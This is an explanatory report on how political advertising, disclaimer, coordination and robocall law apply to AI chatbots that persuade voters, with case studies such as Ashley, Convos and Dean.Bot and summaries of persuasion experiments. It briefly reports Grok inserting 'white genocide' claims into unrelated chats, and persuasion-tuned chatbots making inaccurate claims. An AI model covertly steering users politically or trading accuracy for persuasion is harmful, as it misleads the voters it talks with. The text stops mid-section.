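# How political advertising and campaign finance law applies to persuasion by AI chatbots

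## What election law regulates, and what changes when the message is a conversation

Political advertising law and campaign finance law govern how candidates, parties and everyone else may spend money to win votes. Legislatures wrote most of these rules for leaflets, newspaper notices, broadcasts and, more recently, online advertisements, where a sponsor composes one message in advance and sends it to many people. An AI chatbot composes each reply in response to what the other person has just said, so a campaign can instruct one to phone or text voters and argue with each of them separately. Hundreds of millions of people also talk every week to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and some of them ask about politics. Whether the law treats a given conversation as a political advertisement, a gift to a candidate or neither depends on the country, on who runs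 the chatbot and, often, on a few words in one definition.

### Messages, money and permitted spenders

Election law has three main functions. It defines which messages count as political and requires them to name their sponsor. It limits the money in campaigns, or at least requires people to report it. It also bars some people and organisations from spending at all.

In the United States, the central category of message is express advocacy, meaning words that unmistakably urge people to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate, such as "Smith for Congress". A message without any such phrase also qualifies if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat someone. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) interprets and enforces federal campaign finance law. Under the test in its guide for spenders, *Making independent expenditures*, a message is judged by how a reasonable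 reader would take the words, regardless of the author's intent. Anyone who pays for express advocacy must attach a disclaimer, a statement of who paid and whether a candidate authorised the message. Detailed rules govern its appearance. On television, for example, the written version must stay on screen for at least four seconds and fill at least four percent of the picture's height. Canada calls this statement a tagline, and the United Kingdom calls it an imprint.

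Under campaign finance law, a contribution is money or anything else of value given to influence an election, and an expenditure is money or anything else of value spent for the same purpose. Suppose a voter gives $3,500 to a congressional candidate named Smith, the most that one person may give a federal candidate per election under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*. The voter has made a contribution, and Smith makes an expenditure by using the money to buy radio time. If the voter instead rents a billboard that reads "Vote Smith" and never discusses it with Smith's campaign, she makes an independent expenditure. She may spend as much as she likes on it, but she must report it to the FEC. If she settles the wording with Smith's campaign manager, the billboard is a coordinated communication. Its cost is then an in-kind contribution, a gift of goods or services instead of cash,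 and counts toward the $3,500 limit. A corporation or trade union may not pay for a coordinated billboard at all, according to the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures*.

Foreign nationals and companies that hold federal contracts may neither give to federal candidates nor make independent expenditures. Other corporations may make independent expenditures but may not give to candidates. The contractor and corporate restrictions both matter for AI companies, which are corporations and in several cases sell to the federal government.

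As of September 2024, no federal statute or regulation specifically addressed AI in campaigns, and campaigns could generally choose what technology to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). That month the Federal Election Commission (FEC) turned down a petition for new AI rules. It confirmed only that the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a rival candidate or party also covers AI-generated material. Whether federal election law covers a chatbot therefore depends on the law's general definitions.

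### Why spending limits are weak in the United States

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld limits on campaign contributions because a large gift can buy a politician's favour or appear to. It struck down limits on spending by candidates and on independent spending by others. The justices reasoned that reaching a mass audience costs money, so capping spending reduces the amount of speech. They also thought that outsiders who spend without coordinating with a candidate pose less danger of corruption, which is why coordination matters so much in American campaign finance law.

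*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) struck down a federal ban on corporations and unions paying for independent expenditures and for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. It upheld the disclaimer rules under a less demanding test, exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation between the rule and a sufficiently important interest. The justices held that disclaimers don't prevent anyone from speaking and help voters judge an argument by showing who is making it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023) infers that courts would probably strike down a ban on AI-generated campaign advertisements but would be more likely to uphold a labeling requirement. Later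 in 2010, a federal appeals court lifted the caps on contributions to groups that only spend independently. That ruling led to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they stay independent of candidates.

Canada and the United Kingdom, by contrast, cap election spending. Canada's caps cover parties, candidates and outside groups. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the cap on outside groups in *Harper v. Canada* (2004), accepting that Parliament may keep the wealthy from drowning out everyone else. Britain has capped candidates' spending since 1883 and national parties' spending since 2000. A Canadian or British campaign that runs a chatbot therefore has to know whether its cost counts towards the cap. An American campaign may spend whatever it can raise, so legal disputes there focus on outside spenders and how closely they worked with the candidate.

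### Where a conversation departs from an advertisement

A traditional advertisement has a fixed text, goes to many people, runs in paid space and names its sponsor. Legal definitions rely on all four features, and a conversation with a chatbot can lack all of them.

A lawyer can decide whether a leaflet is express advocacy by reading it. A chatbot's messages don't exist until a voter starts typing, and they depend partly on the voter, so one conversation could count as express advocacy while another under identical instructions does not. Suppose one woman asks a campaign's chatbot about hospital closures and gets a comparison of health policies that never mentions voting. Her neighbour tells the same chatbot that he is undecided, and it urges him to vote for Smith. The operator did write one fixed text, the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before every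 conversation. It may well say "persuade the user to vote for Smith". But no voter sees it, and the FEC's test is based on the message a reader receives, regardless of what its author meant.

Audience size is a separate problem because several U.S. legal duties, including much of the coordination test, apply only to a "public communication", a federal category that covers mass media such as broadcasts, newspapers, billboards and bulk mailings. A chatbot may reach a hundred thousand voters in a week, but it talks to each one separately, and the wording can differ completely from one conversation to the next.

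Online, the same category depends on payment for space. It covers messages "placed for a fee on another person's website", and since March 2023 the disclaimer rules have also expressly covered paid placements on someone else's digital device, application or advertising platform. A campaign that installs a chatbot on its own website may pay a software firm, but it has not bought space from anyone. When a voter asks ChatGPT about the candidates, ordinarily no political actor has paid for the answer to appear.

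The FEC requires a disclaimer that readers will not easily overlook. A poster has an obvious place for the sponsor's name, but in a chat of several hundred words, a line at the top soon scrolls out of sight. The problem is harder with general assistants, because the user sees the AI company's brand and can reasonably take the reply as help from a neutral source. If the company has slanted the answer, or a customer has paid it to, the user may see no sign of it.

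### Five situations

The legal answer changes with who decides what the chatbot will argue, and with who pays. The cases fall into five situations:

- *Campaign chatbot.* A candidate or party runs a chatbot that talks with voters by text, phone or website. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using an AI caller named Ashley to phone voters.
- *Outside group's chatbot.* A body that spends on an election, but is not the candidate or party, runs the chatbot. In January 2024 a super PAC backing Dean Phillips, who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination, released Dean.Bot, which conversed with voters in imitation of Phillips.
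- *Paid placement.* Someone pays to appear in, or to gain promotion from, another company's service. A party might, for instance, pay the operator of a general assistant to show a link to its housing plan beneath answers about rent.
- *Company steering.* An AI company sets its own assistant to favour a candidate, party or policy. The episode that brought the possibility to wide attention concerned a political claim and no candidate. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recount.
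- *Requested voting advice.* A user asks a general assistant how to vote, and it answers. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025 the country's data protection authority tested which parties chatbots recommend to such users.

A campaign's chatbot, an outside group's chatbot and a paid placement all leave a record of payments to which campaign finance rules can apply. A company that steers its own chatbot's political answers may only have to edit an instruction, which involves little spending. When a user asks a chatbot for voting advice, there may be no political actor involved at all.

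### How far a conversation moves people

The poor legal fit matters more if chatbots persuade voters better than ordinary campaigning does. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Several large experiments suggest that chatbots have a larger effect, at least among people who have just finished talking to one.

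Hause Lin and colleagues published one of the best-known experiments on chatbot persuasion in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 2,306 Americans, recorded how likely each was to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot. The chatbots had an effect even though participants knew they would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an account from Cornell University, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The pro-Harris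 chatbot's effect was roughly four times that of advertisements researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. When the team repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

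In a companion study published in *Science* the same month, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. They gathered 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of chatting. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41 percent more than a message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52 percent more. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, while tailoring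 the argument to the individual added less than one point.

From the same experiments, the researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, but nearly 30 percent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average chatbot in the study. They also took a small model whose weights anyone can download and added a second program that picked the most persuasive of a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A campaign can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the consent of any large AI company, even if those companies' terms of use prohibit it.

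Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with advertisements tested in other researchers' experiments, on different participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) argue that such comparisons may not carry over, and they tested both formats in one survey. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of an advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at public colleges, while others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points over a placebo, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. For a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used a figure from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. This gave 5.9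 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. The direct comparison therefore covers only one policy issue and no candidates. It also compares a video of up to a minute with a typical exchange of seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote some 600 words. Campaigns do face that choice, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from time spent. Chen and colleagues found no general advantage for fact-heavy instructions, which helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT, so the mechanism behind the *Science* results may depend on the model.

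Campaigns also use human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders to date. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In each conversation, a participant exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes without learning whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, competitive debaters (four of them world champions) and canvassers from a British fundraising firm with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The researchers measured how much participants' agreement with a policy statement changed, compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

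| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Sixteen hours of paid preparation, including coaching on the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the debaters' deficit to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, compared with 54 words in 95 seconds for a debater, and it made about three times as many checkable claims per conversation as the limited version. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

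All these figures measure the effect on people who had a conversation. The researchers recruited participants, typically for pay, and assigned them to talk, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected text can delete it. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and one recipient in a hundred has one, the average shift across everyone the campaign contacted is a tenth of a point. Persuasion may also be weaker in ordinary use of an assistant. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation. The experiments with assigned conversations most closely resemble a chatbot that a campaign or outside group has instructed to persuade voters. None of them tested a paid link beneath an answer, or a user who asks an assistant for a recommendation and may be more willing to follow it.

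## A campaign's own chatbot: AI calls and texts to US voters, 2023 to 2026

A campaign that runs its own chatbot should be the easy case for election law, because the sponsor is a registered committee that pays for the software and clearly wants votes. Since 2023, American campaigns have tried first an AI voice that phoned people and then bots that answer text messages. Federal law settles some questions about these tools, and the questions it leaves open depend mostly on how a message reaches the voter.

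### From Ashley to the texting bots

In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels's campaign introduced Ashley, an AI caller that phoned likely Democratic primary voters in Pennsylvania's 10th congressional district. Daniels was one of seven Democrats hoping to unseat the Republican Scott Perry. According to the Inquirer's *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI political campaign caller* (2023), Ashley composed a reply to whatever the voter said, spoke more than 20 languages, and chose topics based on the voter's profile. Older automated calls played a recording or offered a menu. Civox, the start-up that developed Ashley, deliberately gave it a robotic voice. Each call introduced Ashley as "an artificial intelligence volunteer for Shamaine Daniels' run for Congress", PoliticsPA reported. No law required this disclosure at the time.

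The Inquirer reported thousands of calls in the first weekend. An Associated Press story in iNFOnews gave the campaign's figure of more than 1,000 completed calls, so many people probably hung up or never answered. Joe Bachman, a spokesman for Daniels, said some voters talked at length but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's phone menu. In a demonstration for the Associated Press, Ashley described Daniels's positions on health care and education accurately, but it also called Cheetos health-conscious. Civox's chief executive expected to make tens of thousands of calls a day within weeks. Daniels lost the primary in April 2024.

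By the 2026 midterms the bots had moved to text messages. Convos, a start-up that launched in 2025, asks a campaign for the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events, and builds an AI agent from that material. Voters receive a short "starter text" that invites a question, and the agent responds to whatever they write back, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Tom Carroll, the company's chief executive, told Deseret News that recipients can text the same number again at any time until the election. The campaign also gets a breakdown of the most common questions and complaints.

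Convos' best-documented job was the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts hired it to text voters whom the group had identified as undecided, to help elect the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received a text and over 10,000 responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). The opening message described the sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Taylor won easily. Her campaign did not buy the bot, and a spokesperson said the campaign could not control what outside groups did. Federal campaign finance law did not govern the race because it was for a state court, but the race provides the fullest public numbers for the technology that federal candidates were buying at the same time.

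One of those candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran against Representative Riley Moore in West Virginia. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (30 October 2026), Parsi had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack residents' support and described himself as "personally pretty against AI". His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters, a decision he called probably its most complicated. He defended their use as another way to make people feel that someone was listening.

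Nobody has a reliable count of such campaigns. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Carroll said that Convos had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and, by July 2026, was about halfway to its goal of 100 for the year. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the rival firm Vector Political, told NPR that clients avoid publicity, partly to protect their methods and partly because they can't predict how the public will react.

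### What the reply figures measure

The figures for reach come from the sellers and their clients, and they do not all measure the same thing. Santalucia said Vector Political had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. At that response rate, 2.5 million texts would produce 125,000 to 250,000 replies, several times his number of conversations. He most likely counts only the longer exchanges as conversations, which would number 12,500 to 50,000 by his percentages. Many of the other replies may be a single word such as "stop".

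In Wisconsin the response rate was about 0.9 percent, so even a large effect on the people who replied would barely change the average across everyone contacted. The opening text alone may also have swayed some voters, as any campaign text might, but that effect would not be due to the AI.

None of these figures shows whether anyone changed their vote. Taylor's wide margin doesn't show it either, because a popular candidate would have won without the texts. A campaign could find out by withholding the texts from a random part of its list and later surveying both groups. The vendors gave NPR and Wisconsin Public Radio no such comparison. They also gave volumes but not prices, so readers can't calculate the cost of a conversation or a vote from those reports.

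### Consent for AI voices and for texts

Campaigns probably had a legal reason to prefer texts to calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against nuisance calls that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". When Ashley began calling, Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Inquirer that he knew of no federal law against the calls.

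In January 2024 some New Hampshire voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that urged them to skip the state's primary. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), released on 8 February, confirmed that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the 1991 law because no person is speaking. It also ruled out any exception for technology that claims to provide the equivalent of a live agent, a description that fits Ashley. A campaign that uses an AI voice therefore needs the voter's prior consent unless an exemption applies, and the call must begin by stating who is responsible for it.

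Newspapers overstated the FCC's ruling when they reported it as a ban on AI robocalls. Elias Law Group's *The FCC Did Not Ban All AI Robocalls* describes two kinds of call that campaigns may still make. They may make AI calls to home landlines without consent, as long as they place no more than three in 30 days to each line and honour requests to stop. They may also make AI calls to the mobile phones of people who have agreed to receive them, such as supporters who have signed up. They can't lawfully use an AI voice to cold-call the mobile phones of undecided voters, the people most campaigns most want to reach.

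The ruling applies only to voices, so it doesn't cover typed replies. Under the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, a campaign needs prior consent to text a mobile phone with an autodialer but not to send messages manually. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the term "autodialer" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, which a campaign texting a list of registered voters has little use for. Even so, Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first message and the AI takes over when the voter answers.

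The stricter rule therefore covers spoken AI, while the experiments on persuasion by chatbots mostly tested typed conversations, which campaigns can start without asking.

### Which messages need a disclaimer

The FCC's rules concern nuisance, while the duty to tell voters who paid for a message comes from section 110.11 of the FEC's regulations. A private citizen's message needs a disclaimer only if it has certain content, such as express advocacy. The FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* explains that a political committee, the legal form that a federal campaign takes, must put one on every public communication, even a message that never mentions voting. So the requirement for a campaign's chatbot depends on whether the conversation is a public communication, not on whether the chatbot urges a voter to support Smith or only compares hospital policies.

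The definition in the eCFR's *Public communication* covers telephone banks as well as mass media such as broadcasts and newspapers, and it ends with "any other form of general public political advertising".

A telephone bank means more than 500 calls "of an identical or substantially similar nature" within 30 days. Calls are substantially similar if they share a template or wording and differ only in immaterial details, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location, according to FindLaw's *Telephone bank*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) applies the same test to mass mailings, which exclude email. The FEC adopted this wording in 2002, when varying a message for thousands of people usually meant changing the name at the top of a mail-merge letter.

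Even when a message is not a public communication, committees must also put a disclaimer on any website or internet application that they open to the general public, and on email when they send more than 500 substantially similar messages. The FEC's list does not include text messages.

The commissioners came closest to the question in the FEC's *Maggie for NH* (2022), Advisory Opinion 2022-20. Senator Maggie Hassan's campaign wanted to text its supporters links to donation pages that split the money among several committees. It asked whether those texts could count as communications coordinated with the other committees, which depends on whether they are public communications. The commissioners answered that the texts were not public communications. They reasoned that the media listed in the definition typically require a speaker to pay for a third party's platform to reach that party's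 audience. According to the FEC's summary, Hassan's supporters also had to opt in to the texts and so had sought out the speaker. The Commission returned to the definition in a 2024 opinion on paid canvassing, described on JD Supra, that matters mainly to outside groups.

An advisory opinion protects the person who requested it and anyone whose plans match the requester's in every material respect. A bot that texts people who have not opted in does not meet that standard.

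### 40,000 texts and 6,000 conversations

Suppose a House candidate's committee uses a bot to send 40,000 voters the same opening text within a month. The text names the candidate and invites questions. 6,000 people write back, and no two conversations are alike. That 15 percent reply rate is higher than any the vendors report. The table shows how the law applies to these messages and to the same bot on other channels.

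| What the committee does | Disclaimer needed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends 40,000 identical opening texts | Unsettled | Whether a text is a "call", or else "general public political advertising" |
| Holds 6,000 different conversations by text | Probably not | Whether the replies are "substantially similar" |
| Puts the same bot on its own website | Yes | The site is open to the general public |
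| Sends the same opening by email | Yes | More than 500 substantially similar emails |
| Has an AI voice make 40,000 calls with the same opening script | Probably | More than 500 similar calls in 30 days |

The opening texts are clearly similar enough to one another, and they number eighty times the threshold of 500. A campaign could argue that they are not a telephone bank because a text is not a call. The FCC treats an autodialed text as a kind of call, but under a different statute, and the FEC doesn't have to follow the FCC's reading. If texts are not calls, they could still count as another form of general public political advertising. The voters did not sign up, which is a reason to count them. But the campaign supplied the phone numbers itself and paid a firm only to deliver the messages, and a reason not to count them is that it did not buy access to anyone else's audience.

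A low price doesn't exempt a message from the disclaimer requirement. *Statement of Commissioners Shana M. Broussard and Ellen L. Weintraub* (2022), on the Hassan opinion, quotes the Commission's earlier view that Congress set no minimum price, so even a cheap classified advertisement in a small newspaper counts. A campaign might have a better argument under the exception for pens, bumper stickers and other small items that can't conveniently carry a disclaimer. But the FEC's sample wording, "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee", takes up only about 50 characters, so a cautious campaign would include it.

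Whether the conversations are "substantially similar" is a harder question. On an ordinary reading they are not, so 6,000 of them no more make a telephone bank than 6,000 different personal calls by volunteers would. The definition concerns communications that include the same template or language. A retired nurse who asks about hospital closures and a student who asks about rent receive different arguments, and those differences matter far more than a different name or home town. One could argue that the campaign's instructions to the bot are a shared template, but the instructions never reach the voter.

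That answer may not hold, because the bot draws on one set of policy documents. If 900 of the 6,000 people ask about hospital closures and each gets much the same three sentences, the committee has sent more than 500 similar messages within 30 days, even though every conversation as a whole was different. The regulation doesn't settle whether the threshold applies to messages or conversations. The campaign would have to search its logs for repeated passages to know how many similar messages it had sent. It could also argue that each of these people chose to write back. That is a weaker argument than if they had signed up for the campaign's texts, but their situation is closer to the Hassan opinion than the opening message was.

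Even where the law requires a disclaimer, it is unclear how often a chat must show it. Under the FEC's rules for print, one disclaimer anywhere in a multi-page document is enough, which suggests that a line in the opening text could cover the whole thread. But in a package of materials, each item that would need a disclaimer on its own must carry one, which suggests that a chat should repeat it. The general rule against disclaimers that are easy to overlook also favours repeating it in a long chat.

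The disclaimer rule clearly covers a campaign's website chatbot but does not clearly cover its unsolicited texts, which is odd given one of the FEC's reasons for regulating the internet lightly. When the FEC (2006) added paid online advertisements to the definition of "public communication" and left out the rest of the internet, it did so partly because people see a website only if they go to it, whereas a broadcast reaches anyone who has the set on. By that reasoning, unsolicited texts should face the stricter rule. The difference arose because the commissioners wrote websites and bulk email into the disclaimer rule in 2002 and did not add texts.

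A disclaimer names only the sponsor, and federal election law does not require a campaign to tell voters that an AI is writing to them. Some states do. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, according to NPR, and New Jersey was considering a similar rule in July 2026. Campaigns elsewhere can choose whether to disclose. Convos encourages its clients to do so, and its co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some people have longer conversations once they know they are texting with an AI, though he called the evidence anecdotal.

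### What the spending report reveals

The committee must report its spending to the FEC whether or not any message needed a disclaimer. For every payee that receives more than $200 in an election cycle, it lists the payee's name and address, gives the date and amount of each payment, and briefly states its purpose. FEC regulations give "phone banks" and "media" as examples of an adequate purpose, so "text messaging" would very likely be adequate too.

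That line shows only that the campaign bought something from a texting company. The report has no field for the number of people the bot talked with, the model behind it or the instructions it followed. If the campaign hired a consulting firm and the firm bought the bot, the line may show only the consultant. This is plausible, since Aaron Sheeks, who runs the AI platform Akillion, told NPR that his company serves agencies as well as campaigns.

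Small payments are even harder to interpret. Candidates have begun to list AI software in their reports, sometimes for modest sums, according to Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs*. The entry for a subscription would look the same whether it paid for a press officer's first drafts or for the software behind a bot that argues with thousands of voters.

### Individual and mass texts in Texas

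State law governs disclaimers in state races, but messages that concern only federal candidates need not follow state disclaimer rules. The Texas rule defining political advertising excludes "an individual communication made by e-mail or text message" but includes mass emails and texts when the sender spends more than the basic cost of hardware, messaging software and bandwidth.

*Ethics Advisory Opinion No. 624* (Texas Ethics Commission, 2025) explains the idea behind this line. The commission told a political party that its leaders' messages to legislators did not need a disclosure statement under the related rules on legislative advertising. It reasoned that signs, fliers and broadcasts are fixed media that cost money to produce and are meant for wide distribution, whereas a letter to a friend or a single legislator is limited and personal.

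If the hypothetical committee had been campaigning for a seat in the Texas legislature, its 40,000 opening texts would almost certainly be political advertising, because they are effectively a mass mailing and the campaign paid a vendor well beyond the cost of bandwidth. That is a clearer answer than federal law gives. The 6,000 conversations are again harder to classify. Each reply goes to one person and responds to what that person wrote, so it resembles the exempt individual text. But the rule is based on the assumption that individual messages are small in scale, because until recently a person had to write each one. The campaign can reply individually to 6,000 people only because it paid for software to do so, and spending is what brings mass texts within the rule. The opinion did not involve AI, and its emphasis on fixed media would favour the exemption.

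### AI companies' own bans

A campaign may also have to follow AI companies' own rules. OpenAI and other large AI companies already had policies against campaign use when Ashley began calling, according to the Associated Press story on iNFOnews. Civox's founders would not say whether any of the more than 20 models they used came from those companies.

Such bans have not stopped campaigns from buying the products. In September 2026 the Washington Post found that 39 congressional candidates had paid for OpenAI subscriptions. These purchases do not prove violations, because a subscription can be used for bookkeeping or scheduling as well as persuasion, and outsiders have little way to check. OpenAI may be able to see how customers use its models, but it has no public duty to look. The FEC receives the payment records but cannot enforce a company's terms of service. A campaign that loses its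 account can switch to a model that anyone may download.

### The FEC's decision on AI and its missing quorum

The FEC could answer most of the open questions by amending a definition or issuing one more advisory opinion. On 19 September 2024, the commissioners refused, by three votes to one with two abstentions, to start the AI rulemaking that Public Citizen had requested. They then voted five to one for an interpretive rule confirming that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers AI. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024) describes the interpretive rule as guidance without the force of law.

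Neither vote addressed disclaimers, texts or conversations. The fraud ban would apply to a campaign whose bot deceitfully claimed to speak for its opponent, but it offers little to a voter misled about a candidate by that candidate's own bot. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign does not endorse. If Ashley had invented a tax cut, Daniels would have been embarrassed and might have had to correct it, but she would have faced no obvious penalty under federal election law.

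The FEC has been unable to take up any of this since it lost its quorum in the spring of 2025. It has six seats and generally needs four votes to act. President Trump fired the Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub, two Republicans resigned, and a third Republican left five months after the quorum lapsed. That left two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. One of the four vacancies is in dispute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* (2025). Staff still process and publish spending reports, but two commissioners can't issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The backlog exceeds 300 enforcement matters, and about a third of them are close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. The lapse covers almost the whole period in which the texting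 bots spread, and during it campaigns could not get an official answer on whether their opening texts needed a disclaimer.

Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on them on the evening of 7 December, in a batch of more than 100 nominees. Their confirmation would give the Commission exactly four members, two Republicans and two Democrats. Its core functions generally require four affirmative votes (Perkins Coie, *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*), so all four members would have to agree on any opinion about chatbots.

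## An outside group's chatbot run with the candidate's help: the US coordination test

In January 2024, visitors to the site Dean.Bot could talk aloud with an imitation of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers had started a super PAC for Phillips called We Deserve Better, which hired the start-up Delphi to build the bot with OpenAI's technology. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman gave the super PAC $1 million, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*. A notice on the site said that the voice was an AI bot and might get things wrong.

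The bot went offline because of OpenAI's terms of service. According to Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024), Krisiloff told Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models after the Washington Post asked him about OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. The new version ran until late on Friday 19 January, when OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and Delphi switched the bot off. OpenAI said Delphi had violated its rules against political campaigning and impersonating someone without consent. Delphi apologised and barred political customers from its platform.

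Phillips could have removed the second objection by consenting. Under campaign finance law, though, a candidate's consent is one factor that can turn an outside group's spending into a contribution. Spectrum News reported no involvement by the Phillips campaign, which did not answer the outlet's email.

### Payment, content and conduct

The Federal Election Campaign Act treats coordinated spending as a contribution, and the FEC applies that rule through two regulations. Under the first, 11 CFR 109.21, a message is a coordinated communication if it meets a three-part test. The second, 11 CFR 109.20, covers other coordinated spending, such as a super PAC's payment for buses to a rally at the campaign's request.

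A message passes the payment part of the test if someone other than the candidate pays for any of it. To pass the content part, it must be either a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that names a candidate shortly before an election, or a public communication with certain features. A public communication qualifies if, for example, it contains express advocacy, republishes the campaign's own material or, in a House race, names the candidate to voters in the district within 90 days of the election.

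A message meets the conduct part of the test if the candidate asked for it, agreed when the group suggested it, or had a material say in its content, audience or timing. It also meets this part if the group and the campaign had a substantial discussion of the campaign's private plans or needs and the group used what it learned. The two sides don't need a formal agreement.

A shared supplier can also satisfy the conduct part, even if the candidate and the group never speak. This happens when a firm has done certain kinds of work for the campaign in the previous 120 days and uses what it learned about the campaign's plans in the group's message. Chatbot vendors are likely to run into this rule. A firm that ran a candidate's texting bot in August would know which questions undecided voters asked and which answers kept them talking. If it used that knowledge to set up a super PAC's bot in September,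 the FEC could find coordination. The super PAC would be safer working from the campaign's public website, because the rules exempt information from publicly available sources.

If Phillips had lent his voice to Dean.Bot and approved its answers, the bot would have met the payment and conduct parts of the coordination test but not the content part. We Deserve Better ran the bot at its own web address, so the exception for unpaid internet messages would have applied. The bot would therefore not have been a coordinated communication, however closely Phillips had worked on it.

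### The Texas canvassers

The most relevant precedent for chatbots that contact voters themselves is the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024), which concerns door-to-door canvassing. In it, the commissioners answered a request from Texas Majority PAC, a committee that works to elect Democrats to state and local office. The group wanted to pay vendors to write a script and leaflets and send canvassers to homes the PAC had chosen. The canvassers would take substantially similar material to more than 500 homes within 30 days. They would name federal candidates shortly before the election and might urge people to vote for them. The group said it would consult those candidates and expected to learn their nonpublic plans.

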